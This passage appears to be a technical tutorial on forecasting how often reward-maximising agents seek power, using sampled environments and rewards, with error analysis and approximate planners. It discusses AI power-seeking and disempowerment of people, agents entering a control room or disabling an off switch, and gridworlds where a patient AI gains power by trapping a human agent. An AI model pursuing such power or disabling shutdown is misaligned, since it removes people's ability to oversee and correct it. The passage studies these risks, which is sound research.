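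With a 10% chance of success, these probabilities are 55% and 10%. An observer who thinks the two kinds of failure equally likely would put the probability of an attempt at 32.5%. Tarsney says that a 50% chance of power-seeking by the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. In this example, whether the probability reaches 50% depends mostly on what the environment does to an agent that tries and fails. The model also leaves out other people. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings. Each has absolute power over the order, but nobody has been disempowered. Power over others matters when agents want different outcomes and won't defer to each other, so a forecast of disempowerment also needs a prior over how other people will respond.

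## Estimating the forecast by sampling

The waiting game has so few states that a short calculation gives its forecast. A building with forty rooms and a separate reward for each has no such short calculation, but a computer can still find the optimal policy for any one reward function. The observer can draw many pairs of an environment and a reward function from the joint prior, solve each pair, and count how often the agent goes to each place. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, which approximates an exact average by the average of random draws.

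### The sampling loop

For an informed agent in environments small enough to solve exactly, the procedure is:

1. Draw an environment M from p(M).
2. Draw a reward function R from p(R | M).
3. Find the optimal values by value iteration. Start with V(s) = 0 everywhere, then repeatedly replace every V(s) with R(s) + γ · max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), until the values hardly change.
4. In each state, pick the action with the highest expected V at the next state. If several actions tie, apply a rule chosen in advance, such as giving each an equal chance.
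5. Follow this policy from the starting state and record the probability of being in each state of interest at the chosen time.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5, average the records, and report the average with an interval.

After n rounds of step 3, V(s) is the most the agent could collect if it received only n rewards. Stopping too early therefore gives the forecast for an agent that plans less far ahead. In the waiting game with rewards of 0.6 for *candy*, 0.2 for *wait*, 0.9 for *chocolate* and 0.3 for *hug*, an agent with γ = 0.9 should wait, but the computed value of waiting exceeds that of candy only from the third round on. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error after n rounds is at most γⁿ/(1−γ). Getting this bound below 0.001 takes 88 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 1,146 at γ = 0.99.

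The rule for breaking ties matters most when many states have the same reward. In the three-colour game, where exactly one of seven states has a reward, the agent waits with probability 4/7 if it breaks ties with a fair coin. Programs often choose the first listed action among those with the highest value. The probability of waiting is then 2/7 if candy is listed first and 6/7 if waiting is listed first.

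In step 5, the observer can multiply out the transition probabilities instead of simulating chance events in the environment. This gives the exact chance of reaching each state, which removes one source of random error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) similarly recommends that, when a language model being tested answers with a single token, evaluators use the probability the model gives to the correct token instead of sampling an answer.

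An uninformed agent has one policy for all the environments it considers possible, so the loop has to start with the reward function. The observer draws R, works out the agent's beliefs q(M), and solves the Bayes-adaptive problem once, over combinations of state and belief. The observer then runs the resulting policy in environments drawn from p(M | R). Solving each drawn environment separately would wrongly give the informed agent's forecast. In the waiting game with the dead end, it would put the probability of the dead end at 1/4 instead of 7/24.

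If there are only a few candidate environments, the observer can run the policy in each one and weight the results by the environments' probabilities, instead of drawing one environment. In the same game, when the agent waits, the observer then records a probability of ½ for the dead end rather than 0 or 1, and the estimate needs 3.4 times fewer reward functions for the same precision.

### How many environments and how many reward functions

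It often takes longer to set up an environment than to solve it for one more reward function. For example, a program may have to generate a building, check that the doors connect, and tabulate every transition. The observer can then reuse that table for any number of reward functions. The observer therefore has to decide how to divide the effort between sampling new environments and sampling more reward functions for each one.

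Suppose the observer draws K environments and L reward functions in each, and records whether an informed agent takes a certain action. Let σ_B² be the variance between environments, meaning the variance of the action's probability from one environment to another. Let σ_W² be the variance within environments, meaning the average variance of the record across reward functions in the same environment. The variance of the forecast is then

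σ_B²/K + σ_W²/(KL).

Sampling more reward functions per environment shrinks only the second term, so it hardly helps once that term is small. Miller uses the same formula for language models, with questions in place of environments and repeated answers in place of reward functions, and reaches the same conclusion about sampling more answers to the same questions.

Let a new environment cost c times as much as a new reward function, so that the total cost is K(c + L). Multiplying the cost by the variance gives

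(σ_B² + σ_W²/L)(c + L) = cσ_B² + σ_W² + Lσ_B² + cσ_W²/L.

K has cancelled out, so the best L is the same for every budget. Only the last two terms depend on L. Their product doesn't, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

L = √(c · σ_W²/σ_B²).

The observer uses this L and spends the whole budget on as many environments as it allows.

In the waiting game with the dead end, a very patient informed agent waits with probability ⅔ if the environment is open and ½ if it is closed. These probabilities each differ from their average by 1/12, so the variance between environments is 1/144. The variance within environments is the average of 2/9 and 1/4, or 17/72, which is 34 times as large. In the nine-against-one example at even odds, the agent takes action a with probability 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the environment. The variance between environments is 0.16 and the variance within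 them is 0.09. The table assumes c = 100.

| Example | Within-to-between ratio | Best L | Environments needed for a standard error of 1 percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting game with the dead end | 34 | about 58 | 111 |
| Nine against one, even odds | 0.5625 | about 7.5 | 1,713, with L = 8 |

With one reward function per environment, the waiting game would require 2,431 environments and 14 times as much computation for the same precision. The exact value of L matters much less, since any value between 30 and 120 requires at most 13% more computation than the best one.

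The observer usually has to estimate the two variances from a trial run. The averages from separate environments vary more than the true probabilities do, because each average uses only L reward functions, which adds σ_W²/L to the variance. In the waiting game, with ten reward functions per environment, the averages vary more than four times as much as the true probabilities. The observer should subtract this extra variance before calculating L.

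The formula applies only when the forecast is a plain average, for which the estimate is right on average for any L. The observer might instead want the share of environments in which the agent is more than 95% likely to take a. In the nine-against-one example that share is zero, since the probability is never above 0.9. But with ten reward functions per environment, an agent that takes a with probability 0.9 will do so in all ten cases 35% of the time, so the estimated share would be about 17%, however many environments the observer draws. With 100 reward functions per environment, the estimate falls to about 1.2%.

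Financial risk managers have the same problem when they simulate many market scenarios, estimate the loss in each with a second simulation, and calculate how often losses are large. *Sample Recycling Method* (2021) uses a standard rule for these nested simulations: the number of scenarios grows with the total computation to the power 2/3, and the number of inner draws per scenario grows with its cube root. For a total of a million inner draws, its example uses 760 scenarios with 1,316 draws each. *Optimized Multi-Level Monte Carlo Parametrization and Antithetic Sampling for Nested Simulations* (2025) also counts the computing time for each scenario, separately from its inner draws, and finds that the effort on inner draws grows with the cube root of that time. For a plain average, the number of inner draws per scenario grows with the square root of that time and doesn't depend on the total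 computation.

### False confidence from too few environments

Suppose an observer in the nine-against-one example draws five environments and 10,000 reward functions in each. The standard error of the forecast is about 18 percentage points, because almost all of the error comes from which five environments were drawn. Treating the results as 50,000 independent draws would wrongly give a standard error of about 0.2 points.

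The true probability of a is ½, but five environments can't split evenly between the two kinds. The most even split, three to two, gives an estimate near 0.58 or 0.42. An interval of less than half a percentage point on either side would therefore miss ½ essentially every time.

Miller found a milder version of this error in real tests of language models. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several of them wrong. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while grouping them by passage gave 1.34 points.

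The observer can avoid the error by averaging the results within each environment and then treating these K averages as the data. If every environment has the same number of reward functions, the standard error is the standard deviation of the averages divided by √K. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. With few environments the multiplier is larger, for example 2.78 for five.

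Even this interval can fail if K is very small. In the nine-against-one example, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five environments are of the same kind. Their averages would then agree almost perfectly, and the observer would report a probability close to 0.9 or 0.1 with a very narrow interval. The observer can guard against this only by sampling more environments or by knowing what kinds exist.

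### Getting more from each draw

An observer who has a list of environments can use stratified sampling, which gives each environment a fixed number of draws instead of choosing environments at random, and weights the results by p(M). If each environment's share of the draws equals its probability, the variance between environments no longer contributes to the total. For the same number of draws, this reduces the total variance by 64% in the nine-against-one example, but by only 3% in the waiting game with the dead end, because the two environments there lead to similar behaviour.

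The observer can improve the estimate further by giving more draws to environments where the outcome is hard to predict. *Variance Reduction Methods*, a set of course notes, traces the theory of this allocation to Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work on surveys. If all draws take the same amount of computation, the number in each environment M should be proportional to p(M) times the standard deviation of the record in M.

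In the earlier shutdown example, the environment has 100 end states with probability 0.9 and two with probability 0.1, and the overall probability of shutdown is 0.059. Estimating this from 1,000 random draws gives a standard error of 0.75 percentage points. Proportional allocation, with 900 draws from the large environment and 100 from the small one, reduces the error to 0.58 points. The best allocation takes 36% of the draws from the small environment and reduces it to 0.44 points.

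A procedural generator may produce too many environments to list, but the observer can still stratify by a feature whose probability is known. If the generator first chooses the number of rooms and then places the doors, the observer can fix how many buildings to generate with each number of rooms. *Variance Reduction Techniques*, a textbook chapter on Monte Carlo methods, emphasises that the greatest gains come from using specific features of a problem.

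Reusing draws helps the observer compare two forecasts. Suppose the observer wants to know how much more often an agent in the original waiting game waits at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0.5. With independent uniform rewards, the true difference is 6.7 percentage points. If the observer gives both agents the same reward functions, their choices differ in only 13% of draws, and the random variation in the other draws cancels out. Two separate sets of draws would each have to be 3.65 times as large to give the same precision. Miller recommends comparing two language models question by question for the same reason. If the two models' scores have equal variance, a correlation of 0.5 between them halves the variance of the difference.

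An agent takes only one action in a given state, so every draw counted for waiting is one fewer for candy, and the two frequencies move in opposite directions. Combining their standard errors as though the frequencies were independent makes the standard error of their difference too small by a factor of √2. The observer should instead score each draw +1 for waiting and −1 for candy, and calculate the standard error from those scores.

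### Testing another prior without solving again

Solving for optimal policies is usually the slow part, and the solutions for an informed agent don't depend on how probable the observer considered each pair. To try a new prior p′, the observer can keep the old draws and give each the weight

w = p′(M, R) / p(M, R).

The new forecast is the weighted average of the old records. In the nine-against-one example, changing the environments' probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.7 and 0.3 gives draws from the first environment a weight of 1.4 and those from the second a weight of 0.6. The forecast for a then changes from 0.50 to 0.66, the correct value.

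Unequal weights make the sample less informative. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative. The change of odds leaves an effective sample size of 86% of the original number of draws. Changing the reward distribution can reduce it much more. In the waiting game with the dead end, four rewards determine what a very patient agent does. If the observer replaces the uniform distribution with one in which the chance of a reward below x is x², each draw's weight is proportional to the product of its four rewards, and 10,000 draws have an effective sample size of about 3,200. In an environment where fifty rewards mattered, the same change would make about 1.8 million draws only as informative as one equally weighted draw.

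Reweighting therefore works best for changes in the probabilities of environments, or in a few feature weights. It gives no information about pairs to which the old prior gave probability 0. It also fails for an uninformed agent that shares the observer's prior, because changing the prior changes the agent's beliefs and may change its policy. The observer then has to solve the problem again.

*Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) applies the same kind of weights to reuse inner simulations across many scenarios, and sets the number of runs to reach a target effective sample size. In one experiment, its design performed about as well as a standard one while using, on average, 1/670 as many simulation runs. An observer could use this method if careful and careless developers build agents for the same building but give them rewards from different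 distributions. The observer could use one set of solved reward functions for both groups, but couldn't reuse it for a second building with different doors, because the optimal policies there would be different.

### Outcomes that never appear in the sample

If none of N independent draws ends in a given state, the 95% upper confidence bound on that state's probability p is about 3/N. This bound is the value of p at which the chance of no hits, (1−p)ᴺ, equals 5%. For 1,000 draws it is about 0.3%, and ruling out anything above one in a million at the same level takes about three million draws. The usual standard error formula is misleading here because it gives zero, even though the sample can't establish that the state is impossible.

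The draws are not independent if the observer draws ten environments and then 100 reward functions in each. The outcome could be certain in some kind of environment that the ten didn't include. If a quarter of all environments were of this kind, ten draws would still miss it 5.6% of the time. When the outcome never occurs in the sample, the 95% upper bound on its probability that holds in every case is therefore 26%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent draws.

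Importance sampling draws the relevant cases more often and then corrects for this with the same weights as before. According to *Variance Reduction Methods*, Herman Kahn developed it at the RAND Corporation between 1949 and 1951 to calculate how much radiation gets through nuclear shielding, where ordinary sampling would have needed billions of simulated particles.

Suppose the agent can reach a control room in one environment in a thousand, and enters it with probability 0.4 when it can. The overall probability of entry is 0.0004, and 1,000 ordinary draws have a 67% chance of including no entries. The observer could instead take half the draws, on average, from environments with a reachable control room and give each of those draws a weight of 0.002. The standard error would be about 6% of the true probability, compared with 158% for ordinary draws. The other half of the draws should still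 come from the remaining environments, in case some of them have a way in that the observer missed.

All these bounds are conditional on the prior. The observer supplied the figure of one in a thousand, and sampling cannot test it. If the observer has also set aside a probability of 0.1 for environments missing from the list, then 1,000 draws from the listed environments without a hit leave an upper bound of about 10.3%.

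### Gridworld experiments with sampled rewards

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, report experiments that use the inner part of this loop, varying the rewards but not the environment. In their gridworlds, an agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. They drew each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, computed an optimal policy for each sampled reward function, and averaged the resulting values to estimate POWER. Harris later released the code as POWERplay, an open-source toolchain that can estimate POWER for one agent or two.

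The single-agent experiments covered a 3 × 3 grid, a 7 × 7 maze with 31 open cells, and an irregular grid of 220 cells. Short-sighted agents had the most POWER at junctions. With a discount rate of 0.01, all the junctions in the maze had about the same POWER, as did all the corridor cells and all the dead ends. This follows from the definition, because a short-sighted agent moves to the best cell it can reach in one step. If it can choose from n cells, including its own, the highest of their uniformly drawn rewards averages n/(n+1). That is ⅔ at a dead end, ¾ in a corridor and ⅘ at a three-way junction. With a discount rate of 0.99, POWER was highest at a few cells near the centre of the maze, from which the agent could reach any other cell fairly quickly.

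In the two-agent experiments, a human agent first learned an optimal policy for its own sampled reward function while an AI agent moved at random. The experimenters then froze that policy, and the AI agent learned the best response to it for its own reward function. This order reflects an assumption that a powerful AI learns much faster than people do. A state consists of both agents' positions, so the 3 × 3 grid has 81 states and the maze has 961, or 930 if the two agents can't occupy the same cell.

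When both agents always had the same reward function, their POWER was the same in every state. When their reward functions were independent, states that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. On the 3 × 3 grid the correlation across states was about −0.5. In the maze it depended on how patient the agents were and whether they could block each other:

| Discount rate of both agents | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
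|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking made the interests of short-sighted agents less opposed, because both had less POWER when they stood next to each other. It made the interests of patient agents more opposed. The patient AI agent had the most POWER when it was about to trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. Harris and simonsdsuo saw this advantage appear fairly abruptly at some discount rate above 0.9.

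They also mixed the two reward priors on the 3 × 3 grid, so that both agents had the same reward function with probability β and independent reward functions otherwise. The correlation in POWER rose to zero at a β of about 0.2. POWER under the mixture is the average of its values under the two priors, weighted by β and 1 − β, so one set of samples from each prior is enough to estimate it for every β. The same is true of an informed agent's forecast.

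Sampling error also limits what these maps can show. In one comparison, the human agent's POWER was 0.680 in one maze state and 0.653 in another. For a myopic agent with three cells in reach, the value of the best cell has a standard deviation of 0.19 across reward functions. With that standard deviation, the standard error of POWER would be about 0.01 for 400 sampled reward functions and about 0.002 for 10,000. Independent estimates from 400 samples each would barely distinguish the two states.

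Drawing more reward functions would not show whether the findings hold in other mazes. All 961 states belong to the same maze, so K is 1 for questions about mazes in general. Harris and simonsdsuo describe their conclusions as anecdotal examples rather than a systematic investigation. They also suggest trying other reward distributions, since real rewards are often sparse and follow power laws.

An outer loop would generate many mazes by a stated rule and repeat the two-agent experiment in each. The results would show how often the correlation is negative and how much it varies with the layout. If the correlation had a standard deviation of 0.2 across mazes, for example, fifty mazes would determine its average to within about 0.06. Each maze would need enough reward functions to estimate its own correlation accurately, because a correlation is not a plain average. To measure the effect of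 blocking, the observer could run both versions of every maze with the same rewards in the 930 states they share.

The results would have to refer to structural features such as junctions and dead ends, because the same position may be a corridor in one maze and a wall in the next. A forecast would need the states that the agents visit as well as each state's POWER. The optimal policies from the inner loop already determine those visits, so recording them requires only a starting position and step 5 of the procedure.

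## Estimating the forecast when environments are too large to solve exactly

The number of draws an observer needs for a given precision does not depend on how many states the environments have. With 10,000 independent draws, the standard error of a forecast probability is at most half a percentage point. But solving each draw takes more computation as the number of states grows, because every round of value iteration updates every state. Suppose a robot works in a building with 40 rooms and 20 doors that can each be open or shut. A state specifies which room the robot is in and which doors are open, so there are 40 · 2²⁰ states, or about 42 million.

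Approximate methods can find good policies with far less computation than exact methods. But their errors often bias the forecast in one direction, and sampling more reward functions doesn't correct that bias.

### Planning from a simulator

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, show how to choose a near-optimal action without ever listing the states. Their algorithm needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. It builds a tree of possible futures:

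1. From the current state, try each of the k actions C times in the simulator.
2. From every resulting state, try each action C times again, and continue until the tree is H steps deep.
3. Give the states at the bottom a value of 0. Working upwards, estimate the value of each action as its reward plus γ times the average value of its C next states. The value of a state is that of its best action.
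4. At the top, take the action with the highest estimate.

The running time grows as (kC)ᴴ, however many states the environment has. With k = 2 actions, C = 10 samples per action and H = 5 steps, this is 3.2 million. Step 3 requires only a usable estimate of the average value of the next state, which ten samples can provide even though they show little about where an action might lead.

Kearns and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is within ε of the optimal value from every state if C and H are large enough. No computer could build a tree of the size used in the proof. For rewards of at most 1, two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, their formulas give H = 101 and a C of about 8.6 trillion, so (kC)ᴴ has more than 1,300 digits. In practice, an observer would use a much smaller tree and give up the guarantee. Kearns and colleagues suggest sampling less at deeper levels, where discounting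 makes errors matter less. One such scheme reduces the running time to its square root.

Any planner that has only a simulator needs, in the worst case, a number of simulator calls that grows exponentially with the number of steps it plans ahead. Kearns and colleagues prove this with an environment in which each of two actions leads to a new branch and a single reward sits at the end of one randomly chosen path. Finding the reward on a path of H steps takes on the order of 2ᴴ calls, or about a billion for 30 steps. This seriously limits forecasting because many of the tendencies in the theory concern patient agents. A shallow search tree leaves out plans whose rewards come late, such as spending fifty steps on gaining access to a control room before using it, so the forecast will understate how often a patient agent follows them.

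The observer can also reuse simulations. *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 1999) restricts the agent to a chosen class of n policies and builds trees with one random outcome for each action. Every deterministic policy traces one path through each tree, and its average return across the trees estimates its value. The number of trees needed grows with log n, whereas simulating each policy separately takes a number of runs proportional to n. Since the trees record which states occur, the observer can relabel them with each new reward function instead of simulating again. The forecast describes the best policy in the class. A class of memoryless policies, for example, contains none that tries the hallway door once and then gives up.

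### Tree search for an uninformed agent

Monte Carlo tree search concentrates on the futures that look promising. In its best-known version, UCT, each simulation starts at the top of the tree and at every node takes the action with the highest

Q + c · √(log N / Nₐ),

where Q is the action's average return so far, N is the number of visits to the node, Nₐ is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that the search has seldom tried.

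An uninformed agent's problem is harder because each node also has a belief about the environment, and updating that belief at every step of every simulation is slow. Guez and colleagues' BAMCP algorithm avoids these updates by drawing one complete environment from the agent's current beliefs at the start of each simulation and using it until the simulation ends.

The hallway with the door shows why this works. Half of the simulations draw the unlocked environment and half the locked one. Only simulations with a locked door reach the node where the agent has tried the door and is still in the hallway, so the door never opens at that node, as Bayes' rule implies. The search therefore avoids the error of the averaged environment without calculating any updated beliefs. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that this result requires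 the choice of action at a node not to depend on which environment the simulation drew. Otherwise the simulated agent would use information that the real agent lacks.

BAMCP can also wait to draw a transition probability until a simulation uses it, which allowed Guez and colleagues to apply it to a grid with infinitely many cells. On a standard maze problem, BAMCP took up to 1.5 seconds for each decision and collected an average total reward of 965, compared with 818 for the next best method. Although this is fast for one agent, a forecast is slow because it repeats the planning for many possible reward functions. At one second per decision, simulating an agent for 100 steps under each of 10,000 reward functions would take more than 11 days on one processor.

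The guarantee is also weaker than for sparse sampling. BAMCP converges to the best policy for an uninformed agent as the number of simulations grows without limit, but Guez and colleagues don't say how many simulations are enough. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2014) shows that UCT can converge slowly, with a worst-case loss that can be as large as D−1 nested exponentials in a tree of depth D. *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) discusses another weakness. UCT is designed to collect a high total reward during its simulations, but the agent doesn't receive simulated rewards, so only the accuracy of the final recommendation matters. A forecaster would do better to use the simulations to distinguish between the leading actions.

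### Exploring once for many reward functions

Sometimes running the environment takes the most resources, for example when it is a physical robot or a slow simulator that can't be restarted from a chosen state. The algorithm in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) first explores without any reward, then uses the recorded data to plan for as many reward functions as needed.

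To explore, the algorithm takes each state and time step in turn, sets a temporary reward of 1 for being there, and learns policies that reach it. It then collects data by running a random mixture of all these policies and estimates the transition probabilities. The algorithm can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach under any policy, because they hardly affect the value of any policy, whatever their reward. With 100 states, 20 steps and an allowed value error of 0.1, the proof covers ignoring states that no policy reaches with a probability above about one in 800,000.

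Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and ε the allowed error in total reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Jin and colleagues' algorithm needs H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, plus a term that matters less as ε shrinks. They also prove that any algorithm needs at least about H²S²A/ε². If the reward function is known in advance, SAH²/ε² episodes are enough, so preparing for every possible reward function adds a factor of S to the number of episodes needed.

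*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that exploration for arbitrary reward functions requires at least H³S²A/ε² episodes when transition probabilities may change from one time step to the next. An algorithm that Ménard and colleagues published in 2021 already achieves this rate, so the upper and lower bounds now match up to constants and logarithmic factors.

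Ridel and Cohen also improved the bounds for the case in which the reward function comes from a limited list fixed before exploration. This case fits forecasting well, since an observer can draw all the reward functions first. The leading term falls by a factor of S, to H³SA/ε². Li, Yan, Chen and Fan had reached this rate in 2024, but with a second term so large that it usually dominated.

| Algorithm | Reward functions | Episodes, without constants and logarithms |
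|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | any | H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε |
| Ridel and Cohen | any | H³S²A/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε |
| Li and co-authors | fixed list | H³SA/ε² + H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε |
| Ridel and Cohen | fixed list | H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε |

For 100 states, four actions and 20 steps, the first term in Li and co-authors' bound exceeds the second only if ε is below about 2 · 10⁻¹². In the new bound, the first term is larger when ε is below 1/2,000. At ε = 0.1, the second term falls from about 10¹⁹ in the old bound to 6 · 10¹⁰ in the new one. Even the new value is too large for a physical robot, though worst-case bounds often exceed what a typical environment requires.

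Each exploration serves only one environment, so an observer who draws fifty environments has to explore fifty times. A new environment therefore takes much more effort than a new reward function, and by the earlier formula for dividing effort, the observer should draw many reward functions for each environment. The method does not help with the building's 42 million states, because the bound grows at least in proportion to S.

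### Policies for new reward functions without new training

Another way to save computation is to learn once which states each of many policies will visit. A policy's successor measure gives the discounted number of future visits to each state after a given first action. This is the visit distribution from the theory of known environments, except that it starts counting at the next step, so it gives the value of that action for any reward function.

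Storing a visit count for every pair of states is impossible in a large environment. If the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights wₖ, we can instead store the discounted total of each feature, called the successor features ψₖ. The value of an action is then Σₖ wₖ · ψₖ. In the waiting game where agents care only about sweetness and affection, a very patient agent that takes the candy gets long-run successor features (1, 0), and one that waits for the hug gets (0, 1). With weights of 0.3 for sweetness and 0.8 for affection, taking the candy is worth 0.3 and waiting is worth 0.8, so the agent waits. Ten thousand reward functions require ten thousand such comparisons and no further planning. The accuracy of the forecast depends on which policies are stored. Without the policy that waits for the hug, the forecast would be candy whenever sweetness has a positive weight.

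Forward-backward representations learn suitable features along with the policies. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman et al., 2025) explains that the method trains two neural networks on recorded transitions without rewards. The forward network F takes a state, an action and a list of numbers z that identifies a policy. The backward network B takes a possible future state. Training makes the product of their outputs approximate the successor measure. For a new reward function, z is the average of R(s) · B(s) over recorded states, and the policy takes the action for which F(s, a, z) · z is highest. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that this method has performed better than successor features across a wider range of settings. Models like this, which learn many behaviours from data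 without rewards, are called behavioural foundation models, and applying them to new reward functions is called zero-shot reinforcement learning.

The prior over rewards determines whether this shortcut is acceptable. A representation with d dimensions can express only a d-dimensional family of rewards. If a maze has 961 states and each state has an independent reward, a linear representation with 100 dimensions captures on average only about a tenth of the variation in rewards. The model would then choose policies for rough approximations of the reward functions that the observer drew. A prior based on a few features avoids this problem if the model's features can reproduce them.

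*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) points out that there is no reason to expect forward-backward representations to be optimal when the prior over tasks is known, because the features should then be fitted to that prior. A forecaster always has such a prior, so a general-purpose model may be a poor choice.

Training can also go wrong. The networks learn by updating their estimates from other estimates, which *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) identifies as a source of learning difficulties. It finds that simply predicting the next state in a learned representation gives competitive results, provided that an extra training term stops the features from becoming nearly identical. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines errors that arise when a model has to judge actions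 missing from its data. Those may be the actions we want to forecast, such as disabling an off switch that nobody touched during data collection.

### When the environment changes as well

Most of these models learn from a single environment, while a joint prior contains many. Bobrin and colleagues trained forward-backward models on data from several environments and found that the models averaged over the possible futures, which is the same error as replacing the possible environments with their average. If one layout required going left at a given state and another required going right, the model learned a compromise that was poor in both.

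Belief-FB addresses this problem with a second network that reads a short recorded trajectory and summarises the environment. The forward network receives this summary as an extra input. A further version, Rotation-FB, also reserves separate regions of z for different environments. The tests included PointMass, where an agent must reach a goal in a randomly generated maze, and AntWind, where a simulated walker moves forward in wind from different directions. Higher scores are better.

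| Model | PointMass, training mazes | PointMass, new mazes | AntWind, training winds | AntWind, new winds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward | 0.20 | 0.10 | 390 | 250 |
| Same, with a label for each environment | 0.92 | 0.08 | 780 | 50 |
| Belief-FB | 0.76 | 0.45 | 680 | 550 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.88 | 0.55 | 740 | 640 |

The plain model did no better than random actions in the mazes. Adding a label that identifies the environment worked best in the training environments but failed in new ones. An observer with a short, fixed list of environments could therefore use labels to approximate an informed agent. If a procedural generator keeps producing new environments, the observer would need something like Rotation-FB, although its scores on new mazes were still well below those on familiar ones.

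The summary network's trajectory comes from an agent that moves at random before the test begins, so no agent has to decide whether learning about the environment is worthwhile. The scores are therefore better evidence about informed or partly informed agents than about uninformed ones.

Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found the same failure in a grid whose cells they rearranged to make new environments. The models could adapt to new reward functions in one fixed grid, but performance collapsed as soon as training included several grids. In this case the remedy was a network that updates its estimate of the environment at every step, using the agent's own observations. They also trained a simulated humanoid robot to copy recorded human movements under varying wind and gravity. The tracking error was 117.2 for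 a model trained without the variation and 132.7 for one trained across all conditions. Adding the estimate of the environment to the second model reduced its error to 121.5, recovering 72% of the difference. In conditions outside the training range, the estimate reduced the error only slightly, from 151.6 to 145.9.

*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) represents transition probabilities, like rewards, as weighted sums of features, so a new environment is a new set of weights. The paper proves a bound on the loss in value that includes a term for the distance between the new transition weights and those used in training. On a small grid, its method reached a policy accuracy of 93.6% for new combinations of rewards and transitions, compared with 86.7% for a method that generalises only across rewards.

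Even 93.6% may be too low to forecast where an agent ends up. If 6.4% of choices were wrong and the errors were independent, a path of ten choices would be error-free only 52% of the time. Many errors would be harmless because the agent could correct them at the next step, but an error at an irreversible step would change the forecast.

### Why near-ties bias the forecast

Small errors in estimated value matter most when two actions are almost equally good, which happens often. If two rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, they differ by less than 0.1 in 19% of draws, since 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A solver whose estimates are each off by up to 0.05 could choose the wrong action in any of these draws.

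If the errors are all in the same direction, they shift the forecast. Suppose a tree search is too shallow and always undervalues waiting by 0.1 in the original waiting game. A very patient agent with independent uniform rewards waits with probability 66.7%, but the observer's estimate will settle at 56.7%. With a million draws, the standard error is about 0.05 percentage points, but the estimate is still wrong by ten percentage points.

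Random errors in the solver's estimates can also create a false tendency. Suppose one door leads to ten rooms worth 0.5 each and another leads to a single room worth 0.6. Every optimal agent takes the second door. If the solver's estimate for each room has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the ten estimates averages 0.65, and the solver picks the first door about 68% of the time. An observer could wrongly conclude that agents strongly prefer to keep their options open. Sparse sampling is prone to this error because it takes the highest of several noisy averages at every level of the tree. Using one set of simulations to choose the best room and a fresh set to estimate its value reduces the error. In this example, the solver then picks the first door 24% of the time.

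The bounds for sparse sampling and reward-free exploration limit how far a policy's value can fall below optimal, so they don't determine which action the agent takes when two actions have nearly equal value. For example, if taking the candy has value 0.60 and waiting has value 0.61, a policy that takes the candy is within 0.01 of optimal, even though an optimal agent would wait.

The observer can show the effect by reporting undecided draws separately. If every estimated value is within ε of the true one, the better action is certain whenever the two actions' estimates differ by more than 2ε, and all other draws count as undecided. The true frequency of waiting is at least the share of draws that certainly favour waiting, and at most that share plus the undecided share. The table shows the result for the original waiting game with a very patient agent, assuming that the estimates happen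 to be accurate but the observer can rely only on the stated bound.

| Error bound ε | Certain to wait | Undecided | Certain to take candy | Range for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56.7% | 19.0% | 24.3% | 56.7% to 75.7% |
| 0.01 | 64.7% | 4.0% | 31.4% | 64.7% to 68.6% |

The shares come from a sample, so the observer should add the usual sampling error at both ends of the range. More draws reduce that error, but reducing the undecided share requires a more accurate solver. Only the undecided draws need that solver. If it takes ten times as long as the fast one, running the fast solver on all draws and the accurate one on the undecided 19% takes 2.9 times as long as the fast pass alone, compared with ten times as long for running the accurate solver on every draw.

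This range is only as reliable as the bound on the solver's error. Sparse sampling has a bound that holds with a chosen probability, at least for the very large trees in the proof. The convergence theorem for BAMCP gives no bound at a fixed number of simulations, and a forward-backward model has no bound that an observer could calculate in practice. For the latter two, the observer has to estimate typical errors from cases with known answers, so the range is also an estimate.

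### Merging states

The observer can also make an environment smaller by treating several states as one. Kearns and colleagues merge two nodes at the same depth of the tree when they represent the same state, which preserves the important properties of their algorithm. Merging different states is exact if they have the same reward and each action gives them the same probability of reaching each merged group. These conditions have to hold for every reward function in the prior, so different states can almost never be merged exactly if each has its own independent reward.

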